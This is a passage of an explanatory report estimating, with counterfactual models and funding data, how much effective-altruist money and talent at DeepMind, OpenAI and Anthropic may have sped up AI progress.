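# Did effective altruist money and talent speed up AI progress? The counterfactual estimates

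## What money and people are in question?

Since the early 2010s, people who worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have funded and staffed some of the companies that build it. Their critics, many of whom share the worry, say this sped up the development of powerful AI by months or years. The usual reply is that other investors and engineers would have taken their place and built similar systems at about the same time.

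The companies are DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and later released ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which a group of OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Each has been a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. "Capabilities" are what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safe they are. "Timelines" are estimates of how long AI will take to reach some stated level, often human-level general ability. People worry about a speed-up because shorter timelines leave less time to prepare.

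Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or work. It started small, among Oxford academics such as the philosopher William MacAskill. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts how he and over a dozen others chose the name after two months of polls and debate. Many of the movement's funders and members later prioritized the risk from AI, which brought the movement close to AI companies.

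Whether any of this sped up AI depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a funder had kept the money or an engineer had taken another job. A lab that did well after taking a grant might have done well without it.

### The money

The firmest figures for DeepMind are shareholdings at the time of its sale. Founders Fund, the investment firm of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, held 4,490,487 of 16,406,358 shares (about 27%) in January 2014, according to *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Pulse's reprint of a Business Insider analysis of British company filings. That was more than any one of the three founders held, but less than their combined holding. Elon Musk held 505,051 shares (about 3%) through a trust. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has called Thiel the company's first "major" investor.

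Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety work, says his investment fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google reportedly paid around $600 million for the company, so Tallinn's fund would have received about $6 million, Musk about $18 million and Founders Fund about $164 million. These are the values of the stakes at the sale, and the investors presumably put in a good deal less.

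In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, which Fortune (2025) ranks among the largest funders associated with effective altruism, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance work. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the funding. It gave no total for OpenAI's income, but said that OpenAI had other significant sources of funding and that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its own share.

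DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015 and spent £44.3 million on payroll and related costs. By comparison, $10 million a year was a serious contribution to a lab at the time, but nowhere near enough to run a leading one.

Anthropic raised its early money in two rounds. Tallinn led the first, a $124 million round that Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Center is a foundation that has since become Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. The announcement didn't include how much each investor contributed.

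The second round, which Anthropic announced in 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it. Anthropic's announcement also listed Tallinn, McClave, the same foundation, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. The company had about 40 staff at the time.

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, in shares that Tallinn describes as non-voting. If all of it went into the second round, FTX supplied about 86% of that round and 71% of the total Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers, Fortune reported.

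| Date | Backer | Lab | Sum or stake | Lab's total funding or price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held in January 2014 | Founders Fund (Thiel) | DeepMind | About 27% of shares | Google paid about $600 million for the company | Pulse |
| Held in January 2014 | Elon Musk | DeepMind | About 3% of shares | As above | Pulse |
| By the 2014 sale | Jaan Tallinn's fund | DeepMind | About 1% | As above | Tallinn's own account |
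| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Other significant sources; grant notice gives no total | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2021 | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, Schmidt and others | Anthropic | $124 million between them | $124 million | Anthropic |
| Announced 2022 | FTX | Anthropic | $500 million, non-voting | $704 million over two rounds | Anthropic; Fortune |

### The people

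The money is easier to trace than the people. The people fall roughly into four groups: founders, researchers, board members, and workers whom career advice steered towards the labs. Several of the best-known people belong to more than one group.

Anthropic's founders are the clearest case. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2021) reports that at least nine more OpenAI employees went with them. They left worried about safety, but they had also done some of the work that made large language models powerful. In announcing its first funding round, Anthropic described its team's past research in a sentence that listed GPT-3 (OpenAI's large language model of 2020) and "Scaling Laws" (on how performance improves as models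 grow) alongside "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The same eleven people can be counted as safety or capabilities researchers, and the two sides of the dispute count them differently.

Paul Christiano is the researcher most relevant to the rest of this report. He worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. He meant this work as safety research, and OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT.

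Fewer of the people in question sat on boards. Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy later served for a time on Anthropic's. DeepMind's investor director was Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, and the company has stressed that its founders always held a board majority. Directors don't write code, so they could affect the speed of AI progress only by shaping strategy or by attracting recruits with their reputations.

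The people in question include engineers who were urged to work at AI labs. "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers", a widely shared appeal, urged anyone who could contribute code to a major machine-learning library to apply for a job in empirical AI safety. Scene Wiki, an index of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reproduces its list of places to apply, which were Anthropic, Cohere, DeepMind Safety, OpenAI Safety and Redwood Research. The appeal specified the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, but named only the company for Anthropic and Cohere, which both build language models. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice charity, has also recommended Anthropic to engineers. The charity's defenders point out that most of the roles it links to have at least some connection with safety.

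This last group is probably the largest of the four and certainly the hardest to count, because people rarely record which blog post led them to apply.

### Who counts as EA-linked?

Neither Thiel nor Musk was an effective altruist, but both appear in accounts of how people who worried about AI funded its development. How much this matters varies by lab.

DeepMind's funding looks very different depending on who counts as part of the movement. If only committed effective altruists count, the movement's share of the company through these three backers is zero. Including Tallinn, a borderline case because he came in through concern about AI rather than charity, raises it to about 1%. Adding Musk brings it to 4%, and adding Thiel's fund brings it to nearly a third. A critic and a defender could therefore accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether safety-minded money built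 DeepMind, because they count different backers.

At Anthropic, the definition of effective altruist hardly matters, at least for money. FTX's investment alone made up most of the first $704 million, and Fortune notes that Bankman-Fried backed a number of efforts to reduce the danger from AI. Moskovitz's part of the first round adds to this. Excluding Tallinn lowers the total, but effective altruist money is still the majority.

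The total for OpenAI depends on whether Musk counts as one of the people worried about AI. He co-founded the company, was one of its early donors, and has warned about AI for years. If the total includes his donations, the $30 million grant is a fairly small part of it.

The lab founders are harder to classify than the investors. In 2017 Dario Amodei and Christiano were both researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this in its grant notice. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. The personal ties among the funder, the grantee's researchers and Anthropic's future founders seem more important than whether the Amodeis would accept the label "effective altruist."

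Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, was also an early personal investor in Anthropic, a direct rival, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources. If that is right, he could have invested to support safety, because he believed in the founders, or simply to make a profit.

From here on, this report uses two categories, one inside the other. "EA-linked" covers Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's group, together with people who reached the labs through the movement's own advice and networks. "Safety-minded" is wider and includes anyone whose concern about catastrophic risk from AI was a real motive for the money or the work, whatever they call themselves, so it adds Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Christiano and Anthropic's founders. Thiel and Schmidt count as ordinary investors. Musk is listed separately because his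 alarm about AI is too entangled with his business interests in it to classify him either way.

This boundary is a judgement call, and someone could reasonably exclude Tallinn or include Musk. But the wider group is the fairer one to test, because critics mostly accuse that group of speeding up AI progress.

### The early sums beside today's companies

Anthropic is the best yardstick because it had to publish detailed accounts when it listed on Wall Street in November 2026, the first leading model developer to do so. It sold its shares at $83 each. At that price, Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. Without them, the value is about $1.1 trillion.

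Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its public offering. It raised another $26 billion in a concurrent private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

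At that rate of sales, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day. Its first funding round, which included money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, equals about 16 hours of revenue, and its first two rounds together equal less than four days. Open Philanthropy's three-year grant to OpenAI equals roughly four hours of Anthropic's sales.

These ratios change quickly, though. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* gives revenue of $1.4 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. The first two rounds equaled half of that quarter's sales, but only four days of sales a year later.

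Anthropic has now raised far more from ordinary investors than from safety-minded backers. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so the owner of DeepMind, a competitor, is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. However, The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

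## How can a grant or a hire be converted into days of AI progress?

How far a grant or a hire moves the date of an AI milestone depends on several factors. The first is the size of the contribution, in dollars or years of work. The second is additionality, the share of the contribution that nobody else would have supplied. It equals 1 if no one would have replaced any of the contribution and 0 if another funder would have paid the whole sum. The third is the effect on research output, because 1% more money or staff rarely produces 1% more progress. The fourth is the catalytic effect, meaning the further money, people or competition that an early contribution attracts. The last is catch-up, the part of a delay that a later start recovers because chips are cheaper and methods better known by then.

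The speed-up is the time by which all this brings the milestone forward. As a rough formula:

$$\text{speed-up} \approx \frac{\text{size} \times \text{additionality} \times \text{effect on output} \times \text{catalytic effect}}{\text{yearly effort when the milestone arrives}} \times (1 - \text{catch-up})$$

Nobody can estimate every term in the formula from data, but the formula helps show where people disagree. In this debate, they disagree mostly about the catalytic effect.

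### The additive model

Suppose a milestone needs a fixed total of effort, and it doesn't matter who supplies the effort or when. Call the total *E* and the yearly effort at time *t* *e(t)*. The milestone arrives at the date *T* when the running total reaches *E*:

$$\int_0^T e(t)\,dt = E$$

Now someone adds an extra amount *X* at any point before *T*. Everyone else has to supply only *E* − *X*, so the milestone arrives earlier by however long they would have taken over the last *X*. Yearly effort barely changes over so short a span, which gives

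$$\Delta T \approx \frac{X}{e(T)}$$

The number of days a grant saves is the work it funded divided by the field's daily effort when a given level of AI arrives, not when the grant was made. A 2017 donation spares the field the last part of the work needed to reach that level, and by then the field does that much work very quickly.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI can be converted into time by dividing it by a year's spending on AI. The capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft is a crude proxy for that yearly total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' guidance for 2026 to $720–740 billion. At $725 billion, the grant is 0.00004 of a year's spending, or about 22 minutes. This assumes full additionality, meaning that no other donor would have given the money. If other donors would have given half, the figure is 11 minutes.

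This denominator includes spending on things other than AI research. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* notes that the money also pays for buildings, electrical infrastructure, cooling and networks, and that some of Meta's computing power serves its social media business. If only a tenth of the total brings the milestone closer, the 22 minutes become 3.6 hours. But the figure also omits researchers' salaries and all spending by other companies, and including them would lower the answer. It also treats a 2017 dollar as equal to a 2026 dollar, although chips have improved a great deal since 2017.

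The result also depends on the milestone, because spending in 2026 is the right comparison only for a milestone that arrives in 2026. For one that arrived when the whole field spent, say, $1 billion a year, the same $30 million would convert to 11 days.

The additive model's largest omission is the catalytic effect, which is a grant's influence on what others do. The model treats each grant only as a one-time input.

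### The shift model

Critics of the early funders usually have something else in mind. A lab that opens sooner gets its first results sooner. Those results attract the next investor sooner and alarm the first rival sooner, and so on up to the present. On this picture, early money moves the whole curve of investment forward by some time *s*. Yearly effort at time *t* becomes *e(t + s)*, and every later milestone arrives *s* earlier. If the world without the early money would have caught up a share *c* of the delay, the speed-up is

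$$\Delta T = s\,(1 - c)$$

Suppose that early money moved the curve forward by three months and that half of this lead was later lost as the curve without that money caught up. The speed-up is then about six weeks, roughly 3,000 times the 22 minutes given by the additive model. Both inputs look modest, but they are assumptions rather than measurements.

Expressing the gap between the two models in dollars reconciles them. If the world spends $725 billion a year on AI, six weeks of progress costs about $90 billion. Crediting a $30 million grant with six weeks of progress therefore implies that each dollar eventually drew in about $3,000 worth of other people's effort.

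Fast growth makes this less absurd than it sounds. Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, moving the curve by three months means raising spending by about 16% in every later period. Early funders of a tiny field might have managed that, if the extra 16% persisted as the field grew. If they made the field only 1% larger and that 1% persisted, they moved the curve by about six days. If ordinary investors would have filled the gap within a couple of years, the early funders barely moved the curve, and the additive model describes their effect better.

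### What extra researchers and computers produce

Neither model so far includes the effect on research output. One way to estimate it is to measure how much labour a given improvement takes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each one-percent speed-up. METR calls this estimate very uncertain.

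This price doesn't scale to large sums. At $2,500 apiece, $30 million would buy 12,000 one-percent improvements, which would compound to a factor with more than fifty digits. The price must rise steeply as more improvements are bought, partly because the easy ones come first and partly because thousands of people can't usefully work on one small program at the same time.

Economists capture both effects in a research production function, which relates the pace of discovery to the resources that go into it. Charles Jones published the standard version in 1995. In the form that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI, it reads

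$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, for instance how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. *E* now stands for the research effort at each moment rather than a fixed total. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. The exponent *λ* is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in output when an input changes by 1% and everything else stays the same. Doubling the research effort doubles the pace of progress if *λ* is 1, but raises it by only 41% if *λ* is 0.5. *λ* can be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and can't easily split some problems between them.

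Rearranging the equation leads back to somewhere familiar:

$$\frac{A^{\beta}}{\beta} = \int E^{\lambda}\,dt + \text{constant}$$

A given level of software quality still needs a fixed total, but the total now adds up *E* to the power *λ*. So the economists' function is the additive model with a penalty for crowding. A small amount *X*, spent at an early date *t*₀, brings the milestone forward by

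$$\Delta T \approx \lambda \cdot \frac{X}{E(T)} \cdot \left(\frac{E(T)}{E(t_0)}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

When *λ* is below 1, early money speeds up progress more than late money does, because the field is less crowded early on. If the field spends 1,000 times as much at arrival as it did when the grant was made, and *λ* is 0.4, the 22 minutes become about nine hours.

Researchers disagree about *λ*, including whether it is above or below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates older estimates for the United States and other countries that range from 0.10 to 0.85. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software in one calculation and 0.14 in another. But Chan and colleagues use an average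 of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster.

The 1.40 comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted the people publishing in each of three subfields of AI. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more computing power. That seems the most likely reason for a value above 1. A value below 1 is a safer assumption for a historical grant.

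Recent work has concentrated on a different number, the long-run return to research effort, *r* = *λ*/*β*, because it bears on whether progress would run away (*r* above 1) or peter out (*r* below 1) if AI systems did all the AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set *r* at about 1, on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would give 2.1 in the same calculation. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three subfields, with 90% intervals that together span 0.38 to 3.2. *GATE* uses 1.25 and allows about a factor of ten of uncertainty in the parameter behind it.

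The literature has worked hardest on estimating *r*, but a precise value would not help much here once the effort at arrival is known, because the formula for a grant's speed-up contains *λ* but not *β*.

### Labour and computing power

Research effort itself has two main ingredients, people and computing power. The simplest way to combine them is the Cobb–Douglas function, which *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) also uses for AI:

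$$E = K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

*K* is computing power, *L* is the number of researchers, and 1 − *γ* is the elasticity of research effort to labour. Economists can't observe that elasticity directly, so they infer it from budgets. If a lab spends sensibly, the last dollar spent on computing power adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on researchers. When that holds, and when doubling both inputs doubles the effort, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input.

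Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70%, based on figures for research and development in general. On these estimates, 1% more researchers means between 0.33% and 0.7% more research effort. With *λ* at 0.4, a field that employed 1% more researchers for a year would gain between half a day and a day of that year's software progress. A single hire usually adds much less than 1% to the number of researchers in the field.

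Cobb–Douglas assumes a fixed elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace computers. A value above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other, and zero means that a lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected headcounts, wages and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and looked at how far each lab moved towards chips as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

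The estimate is 2.58 in the version of the model that counts raw computing power. It is −0.10 in the version that counts how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. A negative value is impossible in theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The effect of a hire depends on whether researchers can substitute for chips. If they can, an extra researcher speeds up progress even at a lab that is short of chips. If researchers and chips are needed in fixed proportions, an extra researcher at that lab adds almost nothing, while a donor who buys chips for it adds a lot.

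The data can't settle the question, since there are only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu concede that their second result could be badly wrong if it changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, later called the earlier findings inconclusive.

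This uncertainty is large, but smaller than the gap between the additive and shift models. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Model | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, $30 million | Other donors would have given half | 11 minutes |
| Additive, $30 million | All $725 billion counts as effort | 22 minutes |
| Additive, $30 million | A tenth of the $725 billion counts | 3.6 hours |
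| Additive, $30 million | *λ* is 0.4 and the field grows 1,000-fold | 9 hours |
| Shift, three months | World without the money catches up 90% | 9 days |
| Shift, three months | World without the money catches up half | 6 weeks |
| Shift, three months | No catch-up | 3 months |

The two ranges nearly meet only when two extreme inputs are combined. With *GATE*'s lower *λ* of 0.14 and only a tenth of capital spending counted, the additive model gives eight days. Someone who wants to know whether a grant sped up AI progress by minutes or weeks will therefore learn much more from studying whether it changed what other people did than from refining the elasticities.

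### Catch-up

The shift model's own weak point is the share of the delay that a late starter makes up. Part of what a lab needs improves whether or not the lab exists, because chips get cheaper and other people publish methods. The rest, such as building up a budget and learning to run large training jobs, doesn't begin until somebody starts.

Let *a* be the yearly growth (in logarithms) of whatever improves regardless, and *b* the yearly growth of whatever has to wait. A lab that starts *s* years late is behind by *b* × *s*. Once it is running it advances at *a* + *b* a year, so it reaches the milestone late by

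$$\Delta T = s \cdot \frac{b}{a+b}$$

and it has caught up the share *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Cunningham and colleagues collect growth rates that can be used to estimate how much of a delay a late starter would make up. The computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and most estimates put the yearly improvement in algorithms at between threefold and tenfold. If algorithms would have improved at this pace anyway and only the growth in training compute was delayed, then at 4.5-fold compute growth a late starter makes up 42% of the delay under the threefold estimate and 60% under the tenfold one. A three-month delay would shrink to between five and seven and a half weeks. Half is therefore a reasonable guess, though the assumption behind it could be wrong in either direction. Frontier labs invent many of the better algorithms themselves, so without them algorithms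 would have improved more slowly elsewhere and a late starter would make up less of the delay. But some of the growth in training compute came from cheaper chips, which a late starter can also buy, and that would let it make up more.

People who expect a lot of catch-up often point to a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap computing power that is not yet fully used. Video games would have driven the development of graphics chips even without AI labs. As the chips improved, more people could have afforded to try a large model, and the first to try could have skipped several of the intermediate sizes that the real labs paid for. This argument is stronger for the 2010s than for the 2020s. Much of today's demand for advanced chips comes from AI companies, so a later AI boom would probably have delayed the chips too.

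Followers can move fast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less computing power for training. But DeepSeek was following a lab that had already shown such a model could be built. If nobody had started early, there would have been no o1 to follow. Chan and colleagues also point out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs, so researchers who never train anything big might not notice how useful a new method is.

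A lab that starts late can't catch up if progress depends on insights that must come in sequence. Suppose a milestone needs ten ideas, each of which can be started only after the previous one is finished and takes at least six months however many people and chips are available. The milestone would take at least five years, and a lab that started a year late would finish a year late, even with cheaper hardware and more staff. Founding a lab early would therefore matter a great deal, but later hires would make hardly any difference.

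The usual research production function rules this case out, because it lets progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a correction that limits how much research can proceed in parallel. Long training runs are one plausible source of such a limit. Chan and colleagues say that a run can take three months or more, though improving an existing model after its main training may avoid this delay. They found no direct evidence on how much such delays slow the field.

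A late start also delays progress by its full length only if nobody else is working through the same sequence. If university groups or Google would have found the first four of the ten ideas anyway, the late starter begins at the fifth. And AI progress doesn't look purely sequential. Cunningham and colleagues note that measured capabilities have risen steadily with training compute across many orders of magnitude, which would be odd if progress had depended on finding one idea at a time.

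## Would other investors have supplied the money anyway?

Defenders of the early funders rely mostly on the replacement argument, the claim that an investor changed little because another would have supplied the same money. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Well-known founders can raise about as much money as they ask for.
2. Investors compete for places in such a funding round, so someone else takes any place that one of them gives up.
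3. The newcomer's money arrives about as soon, on similar terms and with the same side effects.
4. So a backer who stays out changes who owns the lab, but hardly changes its budget or its speed.

People who use the argument usually state the first two premises and leave out the one about timing, terms and side effects, which is the easiest to doubt. A lab might well have raised all the money it wanted without a given backer, but that backer could still have sped the lab up by providing the money six months earlier or by reassuring engineers who were nervous about joining.

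### Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is often asked why he invests in a technology he fears. In a public exchange in 2025, he answered that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative scenarios venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. A critic suggested that Anthropic would have struggled to get started without him and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn replied that the founders would have raised an equivalent sum, perhaps at a higher valuation, which would have meant giving up a smaller share of the company.

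He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Besides replacement, he gave two reasons for it. His giving rises and falls with his wealth, and it is needed more if AI progresses faster. Shares in AI companies also do best in that case, so the investment works as a hedge.

Tallinn had described other aims before. He told Semafor in 2023, for the article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He said on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he also wanted a voice in the companies. He said that his main constraint was not to accelerate them, and that this was why he was always a small investor.

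Displacing other investors and staying small are somewhat at odds as ways to avoid speeding up AI. An investor who displaces others dollar for dollar adds nothing to a lab's budget however much he invests, so he has no need to stay small. Staying small helps only if other investors would not have supplied all of the money, so Tallinn's caution suggests he doesn't think they would have. His investment in Anthropic wasn't all that small, either. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* cites a Forbes estimate that he invested about $60 million in total, equal to about 8.5% of the $704 million in the first two rounds.

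If replacement was nearly complete, whether the policy did good or harm depends on what a different owner does with the shares. An owner can, for example, influence the company. Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns against reckless AI development. In April 2026 he told Manifold that each stakeholder has less say as the company grows, and that he doesn't think he can make any of the labs do something it doesn't want to. None of the labs he had funded signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed."

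An owner can also give away the returns. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* reports that Tallinn has given about $170 million to AI safety work, by his own published list. That is nearly three times what he put into Anthropic, but only about 1% of his stake, which CzechCrunch values at $15.6 billion at the offer price, some 260 times his investment. Tallinn estimates that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, so the stake could in principle fund the whole field for more than 15 years. But he can't sell yet, because early shareholders must hold their shares for some months after the listing. He has conceded that the policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives before investors like him can sell their shares.

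The hedge is a separate, reasonable argument, but it doesn't require financing a new lab. A donor could have bought shares in Google or Nvidia on the stock market. Those shares also rise when AI does well, and the money goes to the previous shareholder instead of the company. But the donor would have made far less than 260 times the investment.

### Date and speed

How easily AI founders could raise money depended on when they tried. In 2010, when DeepMind's founders were starting out, hardly any investors wanted to back a company whose stated goal was human-level AI, so a backer who said no might have been hard to replace. Money became abundant after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in June 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within three months without a product. Anthropic raised its first round between these two periods,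 in May 2021. Tallinn's critic in the 2025 exchange eventually accepted that venture capitalists were interested enough in 2021 for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars from them.

Evidence from the later period can't show that money was easy to find in the earlier one. For example, Anthropic's record public offering doesn't show that its first investors were replaceable, because they may have helped bring it about.

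Even where replacement is likely, it takes time. Suppose a backer drops out, and the founders find other money with probability *p* after a delay of *d* months. Otherwise the lab never opens, and someone else starts a comparable one *D* months later than the original would have started. On average, work of this kind starts later by

$$s = p\,d + (1-p)\,D$$

I assume that *d* is two months and *D* is two years, though both are guesses. If the chance of replacement is 99%, the average delay is about 2.2 months, nearly all of it extra fundraising. If the chance is 90%, the average is 4.2 months, and more than half of that comes from the one case in ten where nobody steps in. If the chance is 50%, which may be closer to the situation in 2010, the average is 13 months. The claim that "someone else would probably have paid" is therefore compatible with an average delay of a few months or of a year,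 depending on the probability it refers to.

Starting the lab this much later would not necessarily delay AI by the same amount. If a dozen similar labs were already running, one more opening four months late would hardly matter. In the previous section's shift model, the delay counts only to the extent that the lab's early results would have drawn in other people, and some of the lost time would later be recovered.

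### Could commercial money have been faster?

A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and a start-up it funds has to show growth before it can raise the next round. The quickest way to show growth is to sell something. So replacing a patient backer, who can wait longer for returns, with a commercial one could leave a lab's budget the same but lead it to release its first product sooner. Revenue from that product would then pay for larger models, and rivals would hurry to release their own products. In that case, the patient backer would have slowed AI progress by taking the place of a commercial one.

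A formula can show how large this effect has to be. Let *M* be the time by which the money would speed up a milestone if nobody else could have supplied it, and *a* the additionality. Let *C* be the further speed-up if the same money came from commercial investors. Then the patient backer's speed-up is

$$\Delta T = aM - (1-a)\,C$$

The backer's net contribution turns negative once *C* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *M*. If half the money was replaceable, commercial pressure would have to double the lab's effect to cancel out the backer's contribution. If nine-tenths was replaceable, commercial pressure would only have to increase the effect by about 11%. So the more of the money other investors would have replaced, the more its terms matter compared with its amount.

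There is some evidence that the terms differed at Anthropic. Tallinn believes its founders didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their initial strategy. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he didn't expect the company to become profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Tallinn also told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. All of this comes from Tallinn or people close to the deal, and nobody can know whether the same founders would have insisted on the same delay with a venture capitalist on the board.

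If investors' willingness to wait for returns did slow Anthropic's products, the effect didn't last long. Google invested $300 million in early 2023, and Anthropic's sales have since risen sharply.

*C* can also be negative. A backer who lets a lab ignore customers for five years could speed up general AI more than a commercial investor who insists on a product in two, because the second might push the same researchers away from the frontier and into some modest application. The effect of commercial money depends on whether the quickest route to revenue also leads to more powerful models. Before about 2020 it mostly didn't, and since ChatGPT it mostly has. Commercial investors would therefore probably have diverted an early lab and sped up a later one.

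### Money and endorsement

A venture capitalist can invest as much as a safety-minded investor, but it is harder to match the effect on recruits. If someone known for worrying about AI invests in a lab, engineers who share the worry may take that as evidence that the lab is responsible. An investment from an ordinary fund doesn't give them that evidence.

Tallinn finds it plausible that pointing to "aligned" investors helped Anthropic with its initial recruiting, though he isn't sure. One critic argues that most of Anthropic's early talent went there because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that much of the company's value therefore rests on that endorsement. The critic offered no survey of early staff to support this. Many of those staff had also worked with the founders for years, so they had other evidence to go on.

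Tallinn sees the billions Mark Zuckerberg ended up paying to recruit for Meta as at least some evidence that dismissing the danger makes talent more expensive. The evidence is weak, because Meta was also rushing to catch up with its rivals. But it suggests that a reputation for taking the risk seriously is worth money to a lab, and safety-minded investors can supply some of that reputation.

Later investors may also respond to earlier ones. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, drawing on CNBC, reports in *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* that effective altruism helped Anthropic obtain much of its early venture capital. That doesn't show whether the founders could have found the money elsewhere, since a company will naturally ask friends who are keen to invest before it asks strangers.

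### What happens when research funding falls through

We can't observe what would have happened in 2021 without Tallinn's money. Economists who study research grants can get close to that kind of comparison because funding agencies keep records of the applicants they turned down. They usually compare applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, so later differences between them come mostly from the grant.

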